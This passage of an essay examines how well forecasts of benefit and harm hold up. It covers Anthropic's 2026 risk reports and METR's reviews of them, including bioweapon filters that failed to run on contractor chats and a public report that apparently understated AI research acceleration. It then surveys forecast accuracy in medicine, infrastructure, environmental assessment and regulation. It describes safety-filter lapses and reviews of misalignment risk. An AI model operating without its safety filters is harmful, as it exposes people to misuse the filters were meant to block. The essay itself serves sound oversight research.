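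Some defeaters are more ordinary. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its filters against help with biological weapons had failed to run on 133 million chats by contractors. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An argument that relied on those filters would have been wrong for the contractors' chats, however well the filters worked elsewhere. Apparently nobody at Anthropic checked for eleven months whether the filters were switched on everywhere, though it takes very little imagination to ask that question.

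### What METR found in the risk reports

Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found three kinds of fault:

- **A missing route to harm.** The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.
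- **Weak evidence.** Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options.
- **A counting error.** Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. We would expect a correct conclusion with inadequate support if the report's writers were already confident of the answer, but also if they were writing in a hurry.

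By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold. The speedup was hard to measure because the models had become too good for Anthropic's best task-based tests to show further improvement, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

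METR had access to the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public report therefore understated the acceleration, even if its wording was literally true.

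METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although Brinsa reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. This estimate is for October, so it can't show by itself that Anthropic was wrong about July.

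Anthropic has responded mainly to the October assessment. Pip White, who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White didn't discuss the wording of the August report in the letter. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, had said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to determine.

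### Imagination, evidence or disclosure

The February report left out partial automation as a route to harm, which was a failure of imagination. That can't explain the August wording, because Anthropic had already noted in the private version that research might be moving twice as fast. For this one sentence, METR could in effect compare private notes with the signed document, and it found a difference in what they disclosed.

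The two descriptions could differ because the evidence was weak. If the measurements had clearly pointed to 1.2 or to 3, Anthropic would have had little choice about how to describe them. With an estimate just under two, it could choose between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausibly more than 2", and the public got the more reassuring version. This may reflect a wish to look safe, or it may be a clumsy summary of an uncertain estimate.

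One sentence is weak evidence, and the rest of the August report doesn't suggest that Anthropic hides everything unwelcome. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the gap in its filters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, was grateful for alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. Anthropic also doesn't have a simple incentive to play down a speed-up in research, because what counts as a risk in a risk report is a benefit to investors.

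The conditions of outside review limit what anyone else can find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for the October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and says that the details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. Outsiders can still question whether the conclusions follow from the evidence METR describes, but they can't look for undermining defeaters in the redacted evidence.

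## Forecasts checked against outcomes in other fields

Few AI assessments are precise enough to score, and companies hold most of the evidence about the rest. In medicine, construction, environmental planning and regulation, researchers have compared what people expected with what happened. These comparisons can be used to test the version of the benefit-harm asymmetry that concerns how probable people believe benefits and harms to be. Most of the forecasts they checked were too favourable, but regulators often overestimated the cost of their rules.

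### What patients and doctors expect

In *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests*, Hoffmann and Del Mar (2015) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 27,323 patients. Most patients overestimated the benefit for 22 of the 34 outcomes with suitable data (65%), and most underestimated the harm for 10 of 15 (67%). At least half of the patients gave a correct estimate for only four outcomes, two benefits and two harms.

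Clinicians' errors also leaned toward overestimating benefits and underestimating harms, but less consistently. Hoffmann and Del Mar's *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (2017) covers 48 articles and 13,011 clinicians. For 32% of 22 benefit outcomes, most clinicians overestimated the benefit, and for 9% most underestimated it. For 34% of 58 harm outcomes, most underestimated the harm, and for 5% most overestimated it. For more than half of the outcomes, there was no majority in either direction.

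These errors do not obviously follow people's interests. Patients gain nothing from a false forecast, though they may hope for a good result or trust an optimistic leaflet. Doctors may have more at stake. *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, a survey of British family doctors, cites a study in which 90% of liver transplant surgeons overestimated the chance that a transplanted liver would still work after three years. But the family doctors it surveyed overestimated both benefits and harms, possibly because they look after the same patients for years and see the side effects.

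All these people were judging treatments that researchers had already studied. Their mistakes show that expectations can be too optimistic even when better figures exist, which is different from failing to imagine a new harm.

### Harms missing from medical studies

Researchers need to know the true rate of harm to judge whether an expectation was accurate, and medical studies may underestimate that rate. *Deaths and cardiopulmonary events following colorectal cancer screening*, a review with meta-analyses, found that most of the studies it included had a serious or critical risk of bias, which probably lowered the reported rate of harm. The few studies of screening programmes already in operation consistently found more types of harm, and more severe ones, than clinical studies did. The reviewers also excluded any harmful event that the original researchers considered unrelated to screening,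 so they probably missed some that screening had caused. They add that studies reporting harmful events are harder to publish.

This evidence covers one kind of screening, so it doesn't establish how completely medical trials report harm in general. But if incomplete reporting is common, patients underestimate harm by more than Hoffmann and Del Mar's figures suggest, and some of the family doctors counted as overestimating it may have been right.

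Professional interest seems to matter more in what specialists write. *Are benefits and harms in mammography screening given equal attention* found that scientific articles on breast screening emphasised benefits over harms. Many authors, particularly those who worked in screening, played down or rejected overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have made the patient ill. Those who worked in screening may have been protecting their programmes, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed in screening.

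*Benefits, harms and evidence* reports that researchers had hardly examined the psychological effects of screening before many British programmes began. It also attributes a steep rise in one type of early breast "cancer" mainly to overdiagnosis. The screening was finding cancers early, as its designers intended, so a team that imagined only how it might fail could easily have missed this harm.

### Construction costs and passenger numbers

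Large construction projects provide far more data. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Final costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, extended the comparison to 2,062 projects of eight types in 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Benefits, usually measured in the first year, fell 34% short for rail and 58% short for bus rapid transit, but benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate on average. Across all types, benefits came to 94% of the forecast. Forecasts were therefore much less accurate for costs than for benefits. However, these figures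 don't cover harm to people, and cost overruns are a poor proxy for harms such as injuries to patients.

The economist Albert Hirschman had a more hopeful theory, that planners underestimate both the difficulties and the benefits, so the two errors cancel out. This happened with Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had benefits 90% higher. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tests the theory on the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits, and finds that costs averaged 1.53 times the forecast and benefits 0.89 times. At those averages, a project with forecast benefits of 150 and costs of 100 would have actual benefits of about 134 and costs of 153.

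Traffic forecasts give a better idea of whether having an interest in the outcome matters. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), rail projects attracted on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5% more vehicles. Road forecasts were too high about as often as too low, though half were wrong by more than 20%. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013), a similar comparison, found that more than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, though it included only 27 rail projects.

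Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that a similar difference in costs between rail and road projects arises because rail promoters gain more from an attractive forecast. In the United States, most highway money reaches the states through a formula, while large rail projects more often have to win a vote. Road projects still cost more than forecast.

### Deception, optimism or selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that honest mistakes would fall both above and below the true cost and shrink with experience. They concluded that the best explanation for underestimated costs was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", but wrote that they had not conclusively proved it. Flyvbjerg and Bester put more weight on optimism, which is the planning fallacy on a larger scale. When the head of a rail company blamed an overrun on delays, geology and rising prices, they replied that the company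 had been optimistic about all three, unless it had deliberately misrepresented them.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the skew can appear without deception or optimism. Suppose ten projects would each cost 100 million euros. Forecasters estimate 80 million for five of them and 120 million for the other five, so the average forecast is right. The government builds the five that look cheapest, and each costs 25% more than its estimate. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this kind of selection may have affected their data.

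The difference between rail and road doesn't settle the dispute. If rail projects have to compete, their promoters have more reason to exaggerate, and officials are also more likely to pick projects whose forecasts happen to be too favourable.

The same thing could happen with AI. A company that releases only the models with the most reassuring assessments will find that they cause more harm, on average, than it expected, even if its assessors are honest and unbiased.

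*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) reports newer data from Sweden. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between when a project first appeared in the national plan and when it was ready for construction. But projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost only 4% more than the estimate at the final go-ahead. Officials rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan, so the accurate estimate usually came too late to influence the choice. An AI assessment that a company finishes the week before launch could also come too late to influence the decision.

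Estimates rose by 60% on average, but half rose by 20% or less, and the most common change was close to zero. A minority of projects became enormously more expensive. Eliasson thinks that early estimates give the most likely cost rather than the average. An estimator who does this can be right about the typical project and still leave out rare, expensive surprises. Similarly, a risk assessor might dismiss twenty accidents because each is unlikely, without considering the chance that at least one will happen.

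Eliasson also argues that the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds the projects, has no particular reason to understate costs, although outside promoters do. If so, forecasts can be too favourable even when the forecaster gains nothing. Eliasson works for both the Administration and a university, so readers may want independent confirmation of this claim.

### Predicted and actual effects on the environment

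Environmental impact assessments are the closest counterpart to AI impact assessments, but researchers have seldom checked the predictions in them against outcomes. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* mentions only a handful of studies that tried to do so.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors could check 488 of them (56%) and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. This rate is much higher than the one for railway forecasts, but a prediction as vague as "some disturbance to wildlife" is hard to get wrong. The percentage also doesn't show whether the inaccurate predictions tended to be too gloomy or too hopeful.

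Predictions about safeguards may deserve more suspicion. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* found that assessments often described measures to reduce harm as effective without transparent justification.

The evidence of a skew is clearer in forecasts of benefits. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) followed 27 mines that British Columbia had approved. Thirteen never operated, most often for economic reasons such as low commodity prices. The 11 operating mines with enough data produced about half of what their developers had predicted. (The shortfall is 51% in the paper's text but averages 49% in its table.) The method somewhat understates the mines' performance because it counts a delayed mine's output as zero and ignores anything a mine produces after its predicted closing date.

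Three coal mines in British Columbia delivered 59% of the predicted jobs and 34% of the predicted tax revenue, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. Such overestimates favor mining companies, since promised jobs and taxes help win approval. Researchers also considered the harm, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Who benefits from caribou decline* reports that pledges to protect vulnerable wildlife went unmet. The province's mining association called the information outdated and said it gave an inaccurate picture.

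### Rules that cost less than expected

When a government proposes a safety or pollution rule, the main bad outcome its analysts have to forecast is the cost to industry. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared such forecasts with later studies of 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only 3.

Some of these rules cost less than regulators expected because they also achieved less. If half of the factories ignore a rule, industry spends less but the air is dirtier than predicted, so regulators can overestimate both costs and benefits. For rules from the two main American agencies, regulators overestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution about as often as they underestimated it. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, they consistently overestimated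 it.

Harrington and colleagues' 1999 working paper on a slightly smaller set of rules gives several reasons. Analysts often ignored future inventions. For example, after 1991 most new American cars used a replacement for an ozone-damaging chemical in their air conditioners, but in 1986 no factory could yet produce that replacement commercially. Analysts also relied on industry for data and sometimes estimated the maximum cost instead of the average.

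Regulators' cost estimates skew high, even though critics usually assume that regulators want their rules to look cheap. But regulators also have to defend their estimates against industry. Companies complain when an estimate is too low, and nobody has as strong a reason to complain when it is too high. AI developers might likewise start to overestimate harms if courts punished them for every harm they failed to anticipate.

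The newest review, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023), covers 28 studies of 13 American environmental rules. Errors in cost estimates most commonly arose because analysts made wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the rules and underestimated innovation. In their 2021 working paper, Fraas and colleagues report that for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than expected. They also warn that earlier reviews, which mostly found that costs had been overestimated, relied on small and often overlapping samples.

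Harrington and colleagues mention one forecast of harm that was far too high. Officials expected a strict limit on a toxic chemical to require the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took steps to prevent this and destroyed only three animals. Because people acted on the warning, it would be unfair to call the forecast a simple mistake.

Audits of whether people exaggerated the direct dangers of a new technology are much rarer. The hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA that worried researchers in the 1970s would be a good subject. Until there are more such audits, the evidence may make forecasters look more optimistic than they are, because researchers have more reason to investigate a disaster that happened than one that was feared but never did.

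### What AI assessors would have to record

To score AI assessments in the same way, researchers would need records that few organisations now keep:

| Record | Example for the hospital's ranking assistant | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A number, a deadline and a probability for each benefit and harm | A 70% chance that low rankings delay treatment for at most five heart attacks in the first year | Counting a vague prediction as accurate |
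| The version used for the decision | The assessment on the day the hospital approved the assistant | Scoring a later and better-informed estimate |
| What would happen without the system | Delays at similar hospitals that don't use an assistant | Crediting or blaming the assistant for other changes |
| Actual use | The share of patients whom nurses saw in the ranked order | Mistaking low use for safety |
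| Safeguards in force | Whether nurses rechecked low-ranked patients over seventy | Treating a harm that someone prevented as a false alarm |
| Assessments of rejected systems | Forecasts for the assistants that the hospital didn't buy | Mistaking selection for optimism |
| The forecaster's interest | Whether the supplier, the hospital or an outsider made the forecast | Assuming that everyone has the same bias |

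A forecast's score can depend heavily on how much people use the system. Suppose the team expects one dangerous ranking per 5,000 patients, or ten a year in a department that sees 50,000. If that rate is right but nurses use the assistant for only half of the patients, about five will occur, and the team will seem to have overestimated the harm by a factor of two. The benefit will probably also be smaller than expected.

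Someone also has to collect the outcomes. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the data and methods when a rule takes effect, and Flyvbjerg and Bester want independent audits. Auditors of the ranking assistant would have to compare its rankings with final diagnoses and measure benefits just as carefully. The European Union's AI Act does not require forecasts of benefits, so hospitals would have to add them voluntarily.

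Many hospitals would have to pool their records, because a single hospital would see too few serious harms to score its assessments. With several hundred scored assessments, a new team could adjust its forecast by the average error in similar cases, a method called reference class forecasting. Eliasson cites evidence that the method reduced cost overruns in Britain, but points out that it raises every estimate of the same type by the same proportion. A hospital could use it to get a more realistic estimate of the harm from ranking assistants in general, but would still have to test each assistant to find out which was safest.
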